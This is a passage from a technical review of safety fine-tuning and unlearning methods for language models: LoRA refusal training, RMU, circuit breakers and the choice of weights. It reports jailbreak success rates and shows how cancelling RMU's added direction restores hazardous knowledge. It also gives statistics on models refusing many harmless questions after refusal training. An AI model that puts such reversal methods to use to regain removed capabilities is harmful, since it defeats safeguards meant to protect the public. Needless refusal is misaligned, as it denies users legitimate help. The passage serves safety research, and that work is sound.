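The last bound is useless because completely erasing the base task does only about C of damage. On this account, LoRA should work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be preserved is complex. The researchers think refusal is simple and reasoning is complex, but they did not measure the intrinsic dimension of either in a real model.

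### Where the linear model breaks down

The theorems compare models at the end of training, and the damage from full fine-tuning takes a long time to appear. With a signal of strength 1, noise of strength 0.01 and a step size of 0.25, the paper's formula for gradient descent implies that each step halves the remaining error in the new task's weights but shrinks the base task's weights by only 0.005%. After 20 steps, the error is about a millionth of what it was, and the base task's weights still have 99.9% of their original size. They would take about 13,900 steps to shrink by half. In this example, full fine-tuning with early stopping would preserve the base task as well as LoRA does. The model therefore does not readily explain why a few epochs of real refusal training did so much harm.

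The theorems also assume that the two tasks' main directions are orthogonal, meaning they do not overlap. This is plausible for refusing to help with a burglary and solving an equation, but doubtful for removing hazardous biology and keeping benign biology, which share vocabulary, concepts and methods. Where hazardous and benign questions produce activations in the same direction, even a rank-1 update with no overshoot will affect both. RMU's sharp losses in virology when it targeted hazardous biology are the kind of damage this overlap would produce.

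Even for refusal, the evidence of orthogonality is mixed. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared the directions of the updates with the strongest directions in the original weights. LoRA's updates usually overlapped less than those from full fine-tuning, but the difference was sometimes small, and for a few types of matrix LoRA's overlapped more. Adding a penalty on overlap during training had no significant effect. Removing the overlap after training improved the trade-off on AIME and GPQA, helped slightly on one set of programming problems and hurt slightly on the other.

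In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference in chat models. On an overlap scale from 0 to 1, LoRA's refusal updates typically scored below 0.1, while those from full fine-tuning generally scored above 0.4. However, the main comparison covered only the eight strongest input directions of each original matrix. A matrix with a width in the thousands responds to many more directions, so an update with a low score could still interfere with many of the others.

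Mou and colleagues also measured how far activations on benign text move, which matters more directly. These activations moved less after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, while activations on jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) moved more. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers. So LoRA's protection in these models came from changing directions that benign text used less, not from making a smaller change overall.

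### Lost ability or extra refusals

Some of the safety tax consists of refusals. Standard software for the programming tests begins the model's answer with a sentence introducing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence, partly because it made reasoning models skip their reasoning. They also noted that it pushed the fully fine-tuned model to produce code when it "would otherwise often refuse to answer". They suspect this explains why another group reported high programming scores for a fully fine-tuned model. If so, the fully fine-tuned model could still program, and its low scores without the opening sentence partly reflect refusals.

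The same thing seems to have happened in Mou and colleagues' experiments. They trained four chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, again with no benign data. Each cell in the table gives the scores before training, after full fine-tuning and after LoRA.

| Model | MMLU | MATH-500 | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 / 67.2 / 69.5 | 71.2 / 60.4 / 70.2 | 40.1 / 0.1 / 7.8 |
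| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5 / 9.3 / 53.5 | 45.8 / 32.6 / 45.6 | 18.3 / 0.1 / 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.8 / 6.3 / 53.4 | 10.0 / 0.4 / 12.6 | 56.7 / 0.0 / 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.5 / 45.2 / 73.3 | 74.8 / 59.4 / 71.0 | 29.6 / 0.1 / 6.1 |

A score of 9.3% on MMLU is well below chance, so it can't come from lost knowledge alone. The model must often have failed to choose an option. When Mou and colleagues read the answers, they found frequent refusals of benign instructions. A user would still regard these refusals as damage, but they are different from the harm that circuit breakers and unlearning may do to a model's internal processing. A method that prevents one may not prevent the other.

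Learning rates complicate the comparison too. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 5×10⁻⁵ for both, so their full fine-tuning may have been much more aggressive than necessary. Mou and colleagues followed the tenfold ratio, with 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ for LoRA, and LoRA still preserved far more capability. For three of their four models, full fine-tuning also blocked many more jailbreaks, so part of its larger capability loss may reflect stronger safety training. Llama is the clearest case, because both methods blocked nearly all the jailbreaks and LoRA still scored 44 points higher on MMLU.

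### The model on which LoRA failed

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. They measured its other abilities with three language tasks: choosing the cause or effect of an event, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether a text supports a statement. LoRA did not give a good trade-off between these abilities and safety. They had expected this because they reasoned that following instructions is simpler than mathematical reasoning, so it probably has a lower intrinsic dimension and tolerates less overshoot.

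Mou and colleagues' results make that explanation less convincing. Their four models were also chat models without reasoning training, and LoRA worked on all of them. Scores held up for ordinary conversation too, not just for mathematics and general knowledge, which might be high-dimensional even in a chat model. The conversation scores fell from 7.65 to 7.64 out of 10 for the smaller Qwen model, from 7.43 to 7.31 for Llama and from 6.55 to 6.20 for Mistral. The failure may instead have to do with the small size of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the choice of tests or the training settings, which nobody has varied one at a time.

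The two groups also disagree about rank. If overshoot causes the damage, the smallest rank at which a model can learn to refuse should also preserve capability best. Mou and colleagues instead found that models trained at very small ranks tended to lose more general performance, while very large ranks weakened the safety training. The effects were slight, and their 14-billion-parameter model did best at rank 16.

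### Refusal of harmless requests

Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure how often their models refused harmless requests, and reasoning benchmarks can miss such refusals.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, report the missing measurement for a different adapter. They trained reasoning models on DirectRefusal as a baseline for their method, using LoRA at rank 32 on two of the attention matrices. They tested the models on the harmless questions in XSTest before and after training. All figures are percentages.

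| Model | Reasoning average | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Harmless questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 53.8 → 52.9 | 82.1 → 82.8 | 0.0 → 8.4 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 69.2 → 67.6 | 63.6 → 33.6 | 1.2 → 43.6 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 67.7 → 62.9 | 54.0 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0 → 40.6 | 66.5 → 11.8 | 5.2 → 83.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9 → 64.0 | 36.1 → 5.8 | 1.2 → 61.6 |
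| Qwen3 4B | 74.5 → 74.3 | 8.3 → 3.2 | 0.8 → 32.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1 → 78.0 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 0.4 → 37.6 |

Reasoning mostly survived, as one would expect from a small update, but five of the seven models refused more than a third of the harmless questions. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill models are two of the three that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. A rank-1 adapter in the MLPs might behave better than a rank-32 adapter in the attention matrices, but reasoning scores alone can't show whether it does.

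The training data had a large effect on these refusals. When Lee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples that reason about safety policies before responding, it refused only 2.4% of the harmless questions. DirectRefusal contains no harmless prompts and gives the same response to every prompt, so a model can fit it perfectly by refusing everything, even when the rank of the update is limited.

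There is one hint that the adapters may help. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that the same model refused 36.4% of harmless XSTest questions after STAR-1 training, compared with 2.4% in the LoRA experiments. The difference could come from the adapters, but it could equally come from other training settings or how each group counted refusals.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also left jailbreaks out of their study, on the grounds that defending against them usually takes more than refusal training. Mou and colleagues' results suggest that low-rank refusal training can block many jailbreaks, though they tested a fixed set of attacks rather than an attacker who adapts to the model. That matters when comparing this training with circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues designed to work after an attack has got past the refusal.

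### Forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers outside safety have been studying for longer whether LoRA preserves a model's old abilities while it learns new ones. In the standard reference, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and basic science.

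After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the HumanEval problems and scored 54.5% on the three older tests. The model trained with LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%. In this case, the LoRA model forgot less partly because it learned less, and Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less. It is more useful to compare models that have learned the same amount.

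The results of that comparison were mixed. With question-and-answer data about code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less. With similar data about mathematics, full fine-tuning gave a slightly better trade-off, and LoRA at rank 256 forgot almost as much. Across the experiments, LoRA generally learned more and forgot more at higher ranks.

Later work has qualified both claims in the title. Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA learns less when the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. For the smaller datasets typical of fine-tuning after pretraining, it found that LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning if it had enough rank, adapters in all layers and a suitable learning rate. It did not measure forgetting. Refusal datasets are small, so a failure to learn is unlikely to explain how LoRA protects reasoning when a model is trained on them.

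*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared forgetting in models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. This is good evidence that the benefit is real, but at high learning rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did. The LoRA models that forgot more had many "intruder dimensions", which are strong new directions in a weight matrix that resemble none of its original ones.

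The choice of task and adapter can also reverse the result. On one dataset in *Least but not Last* (2026), full fine-tuning and LoRA reached the same accuracy, but LoRA caused slightly more forgetting (6.6 points against 5.3). On another, LoRA was more accurate and caused much less forgetting (0.4 against 2.7). OLoRA, a variant with different initial matrices, caused 26.8 points of forgetting on the first dataset and 10.6 on the second. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) likewise found a substantial loss of old abilities under ordinary LoRA, and recovered about four points by penalising changes to weights those abilities depended on.

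Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, offer a partial explanation. In a simplified mathematical model of attention, they found that a low-rank change could be harmless up to a certain size and cause forgetting beyond it. The number of layers had a similar threshold, and keeping the rank low limits neither the size of the change nor the number of layers.

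How much an adapter harms capability also depends on what it learns. Mou and colleagues trained separate adapters on Llama-3.1-8B for safety, finance and programming, with about 4,000 examples each. The finance and programming adapters damaged general performance more than the safety adapter did, and their updates overlapped more with the strongest directions of the original weights. All three updates were low-rank, so part of the protection in the refusal experiments probably comes from refusal training itself and would not extend to every low-rank update.

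## The view that a restricted update blocks a capability without removing it

Sceptics argue that a restricted update preserves benchmark scores in mathematics and conversation because it leaves almost everything the model learned in place, including the hazardous knowledge. They attribute the safety effect to a mechanism that disrupts the model's processing when dangerous text appears. Researchers who examined the internals of one RMU model found something close to such a mechanism, but the evidence that the restriction created it is much weaker.

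### Why a switch would be the cheapest solution

In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe a model's knowledge as distributed and entangled across its parameters. Methods that restrict the update assume that developers can isolate the target knowledge, but Shankar and colleagues think this assumption holds only approximately. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) treats suppressed knowledge as still present in the parameters that remain in the model. *FIT to Forget* (2026) makes the point most directly, saying that an update confined to a small, fixed set of parameters can leave knowledge outside that set, where an attacker may be able to reactivate it.

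RMU changed only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so any fact stored in the other 29 is still there.

Training also puts little pressure on the model to remove the facts. RMU's forget loss is the squared distance between an activation and a fixed vector c·u, where u is a unit vector and c = 6.5 for Zephyr-7B. For example, if a hazardous token's activation has length 2 and is at right angles to u, the loss starts at 6.5² + 2² = 46.25. Adding c·u to the activation while leaving the original content in place cuts the loss by 91%, to 4. Erasing the original content as well would remove only the remaining 9%.

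A very small update can add a vector to the activations on hazardous text while barely affecting benign text. Suppose the activations h have a direction w for which w·h is about 1 on hazardous text and about 0 on benign text. The rank-one update ΔW = c·u·wᵀ then adds the full vector c·u to the layer's output on hazardous text and almost nothing on benign text. The retain loss stays near zero and benign behaviour survives, but no stored fact has changed.

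This switch would still disable the model on hazardous text, because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. In the example, the original content shrinks to 2/6.8, or 29%, of the activation's length, so the later layers receive mostly the fixed vector.

### A fixed vector on hazardous prompts

In the summer of 2024, two researchers spent a few days comparing the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B with the original model. They gave both models hazardous prompts, to which the RMU model responded with gibberish, and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The two sets diverged sharply at the start of layer 8, where the RMU model's activations also became much larger in norm. This is where the change would be expected, because the input to layer 8 is the output of layer 7, where RMU computes its loss.

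A separate measurement supports this. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) measured the angle between u and the activations on hazardous text. As c increased, the activations aligned with u until most had a cosine similarity close to 1. A larger c also lowered MMLU scores significantly.

The two researchers next cancelled the added directions, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, and tested the model again. Its answers became coherent, and it regained about 71% of the score it had lost on the WMDP biology questions and 45% of the loss on cybersecurity. Based on the scores that Li and colleagues published for this model, biology accuracy would be about 54%, compared with 31.2% after unlearning and 63.7% before. Cybersecurity accuracy would be about 35%, compared with 28.2% after unlearning and 44.0% before.

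The regained score is strong evidence that much of the knowledge had survived. Cancelling a direction adds no knowledge to the model, and two vectors cannot store the answers to more than 3,000 questions.

### What did not come back

The repair did not restore more than a quarter of the lost biology score or more than half of the lost cybersecurity score. The repaired model was fluent, but it wrongly answered at least one question that the original model had answered correctly. The researchers called this remaining loss deep unlearning and concluded that RMU works partly by blocking knowledge and partly by making it inaccessible in some more lasting way.

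The researchers suggested a mechanism for the deep part. Each neuron in an MLP has input weights, which determine when it fires, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the activation. RMU's code changes only the output weights, about 176 million of the 528 million weights in the three MLPs. The neurons that already fired on hazardous text were therefore the natural candidates to write the fixed vector. If training repurposed them, it destroyed what they used to contribute. Their preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive.

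If they are right, the restriction may have caused some of the real removal. With the input weights frozen, training could not give neurons new conditions for firing, so it had to overwrite neurons that the hazardous topics already used. Another possibility is that the repair was incomplete. It cancelled one average direction per topic, so any disruption that varied from prompt to prompt would have remained. The part of the lost score that the repair did not recover is therefore an upper limit on how much RMU removed.

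Li and colleagues' own probes seem to be evidence against this view. Linear probes trained on half of the WMDP questions identified the right answers to the other half only slightly more often than chance at every layer. The researchers concluded that RMU does more than superficially hide the information.

The two results are compatible, because a probe reads activations and the facts are stored in the weights. If the fixed vector prevents later layers from looking up a fact, that fact never appears in the activations, even when the weights that store it are untouched. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that RMU moves the activations for all forget-set text towards the same target. In the extreme case, every question would produce the same activation, and no probe could tell them apart. The failed probes are good evidence that the model doesn't work out the answer internally and then withhold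 it, but they provide little evidence of what the frozen weights could still do with undisturbed input.

RMU also holds up fairly well against people who can't alter the model's internals. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for adversarial text against Yi-34B, with and without RMU, using one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, but the RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found hazardous text harder to extract from an RMU model than from the original. *PrivUn* (2026), which tested the removal of private information, classes RMU among the methods that achieved both shallow and deep forgetting.

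One of RMU's developers replied to the 2024 analysis that the team had mostly been thinking of models accessed through an API. A customer may fine-tune such a model, but the company can apply unlearning afterwards, just before serving it. A block may be enough in that setting, because outsiders can't reach it. The same developer wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning and thought "circuit breaking" might describe it better. Anyone with the weights can reach the block, which fits Li and colleagues' suspicion that RMU obscures knowledge more than it removes it.

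### Circuit breakers and detectors

In the published plots, RR's effect on activations also looks like a switch. When Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer, RR changed the activations from layer 10 onwards while the model was still processing the input. With another prompt, the activations changed only after the model had started generating text. They also often grew much larger in norm, although RR's rerouting loss does not depend on norm.

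Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, so they did not expect much change before layer 10. The lack of change at layer 5 therefore does not prove that the early layers kept their knowledge. The plots show where RR interferes with processing, but not whether the knowledge behind the harmful answer survives.

A less noticed experiment in the same paper is more informative. Zou and colleagues left the refusal-trained models' weights unchanged and trained a small classifier to recognise harmful content from their activations. When the classifier flagged a token, generation stopped and a refusal replaced the answer. They set the threshold so that the classifier triggered refusals on about as many harmless requests as RR did. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over four kinds of attack and a no-attack baseline.

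| Model | Refusal training only | With linear classifier | With small neural classifier | With RR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

The classifier achieved most of RR's improvement without removing anything from the model. The comparison somewhat overstates the classifier's effectiveness, because the attackers did not know it was there and did not try to fool it. Even so, a low attack success rate is not evidence that a model has lost a capability.

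The RMU result may not carry over to RR. RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards one vector, which makes the disruption easy to find and cancel. RR only requires the new activation to be at right angles to the old one, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions qualify. Zou and colleagues tested an attack that manipulates activations directly. It succeeded on 91.2% of requests against the original Llama-3 and on 8.7% with RR. However, the attack altered directions associated with refusal rather than trying to reverse RR's change, so the result doesn't show how much of the capability remained.

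### Shallow unlearning with every weight trainable

If unlearning were shallow because weights were frozen, full fine-tuning should remove knowledge more thoroughly. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied two methods that they class as full-parameter fine-tuning. Gradient Difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a retain loss, and direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer one answer over another. They applied both methods to Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to remove ten familiar concepts from each model, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games.

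Hong and colleagues treat an MLP as a memory. Its last matrix holds value vectors, which store facts, and the earlier part computes a coefficient that sets how strongly each vector is weighted. They restored one component at a time to its original state, across five neighbouring layers at once, and scored how far the model's predictions returned to the original ones, with 1 meaning a full return.

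Hong and colleagues found that restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 wherever they tried it. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more, and restoring both the coefficients and the attention outputs brought the peak above 0.9. They concluded that unlearning had changed how the models retrieve knowledge and had left the stored knowledge essentially intact.

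Cancelling a direction in the RMU model gives more convincing evidence than restoring coefficients, because it brings in almost no outside information. The restored coefficients come from the original model as it processes the same question. By the last few layers, that model has largely computed its answer, so inserting its coefficients partly supplies the answer to the unlearned model. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the unlearned model could still have produced the answer on its own. The value-vector result does not have this problem, and it suggests that full fine-tuning had changed the stored facts very little.

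*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a related pattern, in which some neurons learn to suppress the target knowledge while the knowledge stays in place. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "cover layers" for the few layers that do the suppressing, and adds that they obstruct further unlearning. Once those layers stop a fact from reaching the output, changing the weights that store it no longer affects the loss, so the gradient for those weights shrinks.

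A model with two weights shows how training can block a capability without removing it. An early layer retrieves a fact with strength k, and a later layer passes it on with strength s, so the output is s·k. The weights start at k = 3 and s = 1, and both are trained to minimise ½(s·k)². The gradient is s·k² = 9 for s and s²·k = 3 for k, so s falls three times as fast at first. With small steps, k² − s² stays at 8, and training ends with s = 0 and k = √8, or about 2.83. The output is then zero, but the early layer still retrieves the fact with 94% of its original strength. Both gradients are also zero, so more training changes nothing.

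Nothing was frozen in that example. If s is frozen at 1, training has to bring k to zero, which removes the fact. If k is frozen instead, training can change only s, and the fact stays intact. Freezing weights can therefore make unlearning deeper or shallower, depending on which ones are frozen.

Guo and colleagues' remedy works like the version with s frozen. They first apply Gradient Difference to all the weights. They then take a block of neighbouring layers from the result, put it into the original model and train only that block to unlearn, so the surrounding layers can't change to compensate for it. They return the block to the unlearned model and repeat with the next one. They choose blocks by knowledge density, which is the summed size of the forget-set gradients in each layer.

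The restricted step seems to help. On hazardous-knowledge questions, accuracy after a relearning test was 38.8% with the full method and 62.4% with Gradient Difference alone. But the method also depended on the unrestricted first stage, and without it accuracy after relearning was 56.6%. The paper infers from results like these that cover layers block the gradient, but it doesn't measure the gradient before and after such layers form.

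Knowledge density is also a doubtful measure of where facts are stored. It was highest in the last two layers, which Guo and colleagues excluded because they thought the high values reflected those layers' role in producing output. The preprint *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that unlearning was poor when only those two layers were trained. A layer can have a large gradient because it strongly influences the answer, even if it doesn't store the fact.

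### Whether freezing is the cause

Cancelling one direction in one model supports the claim that RMU is shallow. It can't show that RMU is shallow because it trains few weights, since there was no version of the model trained with the same loss and more trainable weights.

One reason to doubt the second claim for RMU is that RMU computes its loss at layer 7, so even full fine-tuning would leave the 24 later layers and their stored facts unchanged. It would train only layers 0 to 4 and the remaining weights in layers 5 to 7 in addition to what RMU already trains. That might have removed more of the capability, or it might have made the switch easier to build.

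Shankar and colleagues' survey also gives reason to doubt that restriction is the main problem. They distinguish suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting, in which the model ends up equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. None of the methods they review achieves true forgetting, including gradient ascent with no restriction on the weights. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) even claims that updates to a few well-chosen layers survive quantization better than updates spread over the whole model.

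*FIT to Forget* opposes small updates less broadly than its warning suggests. It argues against choosing the same few layers regardless of what the model is supposed to forget. Its own method scores every layer for each unlearning request and trains only the highest-scoring ones. In four models of six to eight billion parameters, the high scores were concentrated in compact groups of layers that differed from one request to the next.

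A direct test would train two copies of the same model with RMU's loss, one with only the usual three layers trainable and the other with every weight up to layer 7 trainable. If both copies had forgotten equally, and cancelling the added direction raised the first copy's scores more than the second's, that would show the restriction had made the unlearning shallower.

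## The view that the choice of weights matters more than their number

RMU did far less damage to Zephyr-7B than LLMU, an older unlearning method, even though Li and colleagues ran LLMU with a low-rank adapter and RMU puts no limit on the rank of its update. This result is consistent with the view that where an update acts matters more than its size. On this view, a small update in the wrong place can do more harm than a larger one in the right place, so developers should choose weights or directions by their effect on benign text.

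The argument starts from the fact that an update ΔW shifts a matrix's output by ΔW·h, where h is the input activation. Suppose the matrix has width 4,096 and benign text produces activations in only 1,000 independent directions. A rank-3,096 update that responds only to the other directions leaves the output on benign text unchanged, while a rank-1 update that responds to one of the 1,000 can ruin it.

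A good test of this view would keep the number of trainable weights fixed and change only which ones are trained. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did this by comparing three blocks of 16 layers, and found that the middle block gave the best trade-off. Most methods for choosing weights are supported by a weaker comparison, between a chosen subset and the whole model, which doesn't separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of training fewer weights.

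### Choosing layers

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, score every layer before unlearning starts. They compute the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss on small samples, measure the length of each gradient within the layer, and divide one by the other:

S = G_forget / (G_retain + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They then train the highest-scoring layers and freeze the rest.

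The ratio makes sense for small steps. If training moves a layer's weights a short distance s along the forget gradient, the forget loss changes by about s·G_forget and the retain loss by at most about s·G_retain. With G_forget = 4 and G_retain = 1, each unit of forgetting causes at most 0.25 units of damage. If G_retain is 8 instead, it could cause 2. These are worst cases. When the two gradients are at right angles, the retain loss hardly changes, however long its gradient is. The score doesn't account for this because it compares only the gradients' lengths.

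Wang and colleagues tested the score on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. The model first learns about all of them and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10%. Training only the chosen layers instead of all layers raised utility by an average of 14.5% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 19.0% for an eight-billion-parameter one on the 1% and 5% tasks. The measure of reproducing forgotten answers got worse by only 1.5% and 0.5%.

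The chosen layers often made up most of the model. In the smaller model they were 10 of 16 layers, and in the larger one they were 20 of 32 for every task except the easiest, which used 5. No control run used the same number of randomly picked layers, so the gain may come partly from freezing about a third of the network, regardless of which layers were frozen.

Causal tracing is another way to pick layers. The researcher adds noise to the words that name a fact's subject, so that the model no longer answers correctly, and then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer carries the fact. A team in the unlearning competition at SemEval 2025, an annual series of language-processing contests, used causal tracing to choose layers and froze the upper ones. Their model kept 88% of its baseline MMLU accuracy. RMU kept about 98%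 on Zephyr-7B, but the models and tasks differed. Causal tracing tests only the facts to be forgotten, so it can't show what else the chosen layers do on benign text.

Comparisons between layers can also mislead when the loss suits some layers better than others. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* found that the unlearning method RMU works less well in middle and late layers. RMU pushes activations towards a vector of fixed length c, and the paper found that the forget loss fails to converge when activations on forget-set text are longer than c. The proposed fix, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the length of those activations, and unlearning then worked in most layers without extra computation. At least part of the apparent effect of layer choice therefore came from a badly scaled c.

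### Choosing individual weights

A layer does many things at once, so some researchers choose weights individually. Kim and Han (2025), in *GRAIL*, wanted a model to forget private details and copyrighted excerpts without losing related harmless personal information and fair-use or public-domain text. They used a dataset for each of these four kinds of text. The model had learned all four datasets through LoRA adapters, and the masks apply to the adapters' weights.

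The procedure has five steps.

1. Replace the answer in each example with a random one and compute the gradient of the loss. Do this three times and average the results.
2. For each dataset, average the size of every weight's gradient over the examples, and list the top k% of weights in each layer.
3. Freeze every weight that appears on a list for removal and also on a list for keeping. Here k is 10%.
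4. Freeze every weight that appears on both lists for keeping. Here k is 20%.
5. Train the remaining weights, with gradient ascent on the text to remove and ordinary gradient descent on the text to keep.

Suppose a layer has eight weights and, for simplicity, steps 3 and 4 use the same lists. The removal lists are {1, 2, 3} for private text and {3, 4} for copyrighted text, and the lists for keeping are {2, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, respectively. Step 3 freezes weights 2 and 4, and step 4 freezes weight 5. Weight 6 stays trainable even though it matters for copyrighted text that the model should keep.

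With Kim and Han's settings, the masks can freeze at most 40% of a layer's adapter weights. The table shows the results on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Removal success is the percentage of cases in which the model no longer predicts the original answer, and retention success is the percentage in which it still does.

| Masks in use | Private text: removal | Private text: retention | Copyrighted text: removal | Copyrighted text: retention |
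| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 94.17 | 75.18 | 99.95 | 78.08 |
| Step 4 only | 94.62 | 72.84 | 98.77 | 89.70 |
| Step 3 only | 91.11 | 78.68 | 96.50 | 92.23 |
| Both | 90.72 | 85.34 | 98.75 | 93.87 |

Together, the masks improved retention by 10 points on private text and 16 on copyrighted text, and reduced removal by 3 points and 1 point respectively. They also mostly preserved general ability. The average over five benchmarks fell from 43.8% to 42.0%, whereas it fell to 38.4% with MemFlex, an earlier method that localises knowledge by layer. But reading comprehension fell from 43.6% to 32.5%.

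Kim and Han did not test a random mask of the same size either. Retention rose steadily as they froze a larger share of the weights, so the number of frozen weights probably mattered as well as which ones they froze.

The retain data made an even bigger difference than the masks. In a baseline without masks, Kim and Han combined gradient ascent on the text to be removed with gradient descent on other text, the retain data. When the retain data came from the same domains as the text to be removed, the model retained 59.6% of the private-domain material and 77.7% of the copyright-domain material. When it came from other domains, the model retained only 2.4% and 3.3%.

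### Weights that serve both purposes

Masks work best when the unwanted knowledge is stored in separate weights, but in Kim and Han's models it mostly was not. Within a domain, the top 10% of weights for removal and the top 10% for retention overlapped by up to 61% (the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on either). Two random lists of that length would overlap by about 5%.

In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) used Fisher information to score how important each weight in an image classifier was, once for the data to keep and once for the data to delete. Only 0.06% of the weights mattered mainly for the deleted data. About 90% mattered little for either set, and the unwanted knowledge was mostly in weights that both sets used. They tested ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and a simpler convolutional network, so the results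 may not carry over to language models.

This explains one of the negative results that Vahedifar and colleagues list in an appendix. They first measured importance on the forget data alone, but many of the highest-scoring weights were also important for the retained classes, and changing them reduced accuracy on those classes. Resetting every weight with a high forget score removed the unwanted information but also destroyed retained knowledge. The appendix gives no figures for either failure. Still, they suggest that any score based only on forget-set gradients could have the same problem, including the knowledge density that Guo and colleagues used to choose layers.

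GRAIL freezes such contested weights. Vahedifar and colleagues change them, but remove the part of each step that would affect the retain loss. If g_f is the forget gradient and g_r the retain gradient, the step follows

g_f − (g_f·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

For example, if g_f is (3, 4) and g_r is (1, 0), the step follows (0, 4). To a first approximation, this raises the forget loss and leaves the retain loss unchanged. The approximation holds only for small steps, so the researchers cap the total distance the weights can move, then repair the remaining damage by training on retain data.

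The method did poorly when the deleted images were a subclass of a class the network had to keep. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images, ResNet-18 still recognised 74.3% of the deleted images, compared with 24.0% for a network retrained without them. For the simpler network the figures were 50.0% and 23.3%. Vahedifar and colleagues explain that a subclass shares almost all its important weights with its parent class. Hazardous virology may share its important weights with ordinary biology in the same way, in which case no mask could separate the two cleanly.

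In a further experiment, they made the opposite choice. To stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing nudity, they froze the 1% of weights most important for the forget set and the 1% most important for the retain set, and trained the rest. This left at least 98% of the weights trainable, though each could move only a tiny distance. The model learned to produce what it would have produced for a different prompt, and it suppressed nudity better than the closest competing method. An update can therefore change behaviour without changing the weights most important to it. But sceptics would reasonably call this a redirection, since the weights that mattered most for the unwanted images were unchanged.

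### Choosing directions

Hazardous and benign text may use different directions in the activations even when they use the same weights. Null-space projection is meant to exploit this difference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, adapted it from earlier work on editing individual facts in a model. Their method, UUE, inserts a square matrix U after the MLP in several layers and freezes everything else. U starts as the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, and unlearning adds an update ΔU to it.

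For a benign activation h, the update shifts the output by ΔU·h. If H_R is a matrix with one column for every token in the retain set, the combined shift is ΔU·H_R, which should be close to zero. H_R may have millions of columns, so it is easier to work with the Gram matrix

G = H_R·H_Rᵀ

which is only as wide as one activation. For any direction w of length 1, wᵀGw is the sum, over all benign tokens, of the squared component of the activation along w. It therefore measures how much benign text uses that direction. The eigenvectors of G are a complete set of perpendicular directions w₁, w₂ and so on, and each eigenvalue v_i is the usage of w_i.

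Real activations rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Wang and colleagues choose a small threshold γ and keep the directions whose eigenvalue is below it. If these directions are the columns of W₂, the projector is

N = W₂·W₂ᵀ

Multiplying an activation by N removes every component that benign text uses heavily. The method then allows only updates of the form E = ΔU·N, which do not respond to the removed components. The squared size of the shift on benign text is

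‖E·H_R‖² = Σ v_i·‖E·w_i‖²

For directions with an eigenvalue of γ or more, E·w_i is zero. For all others v_i is less than γ, so the sum can't exceed γ·‖E‖². Taking square roots gives the guarantee

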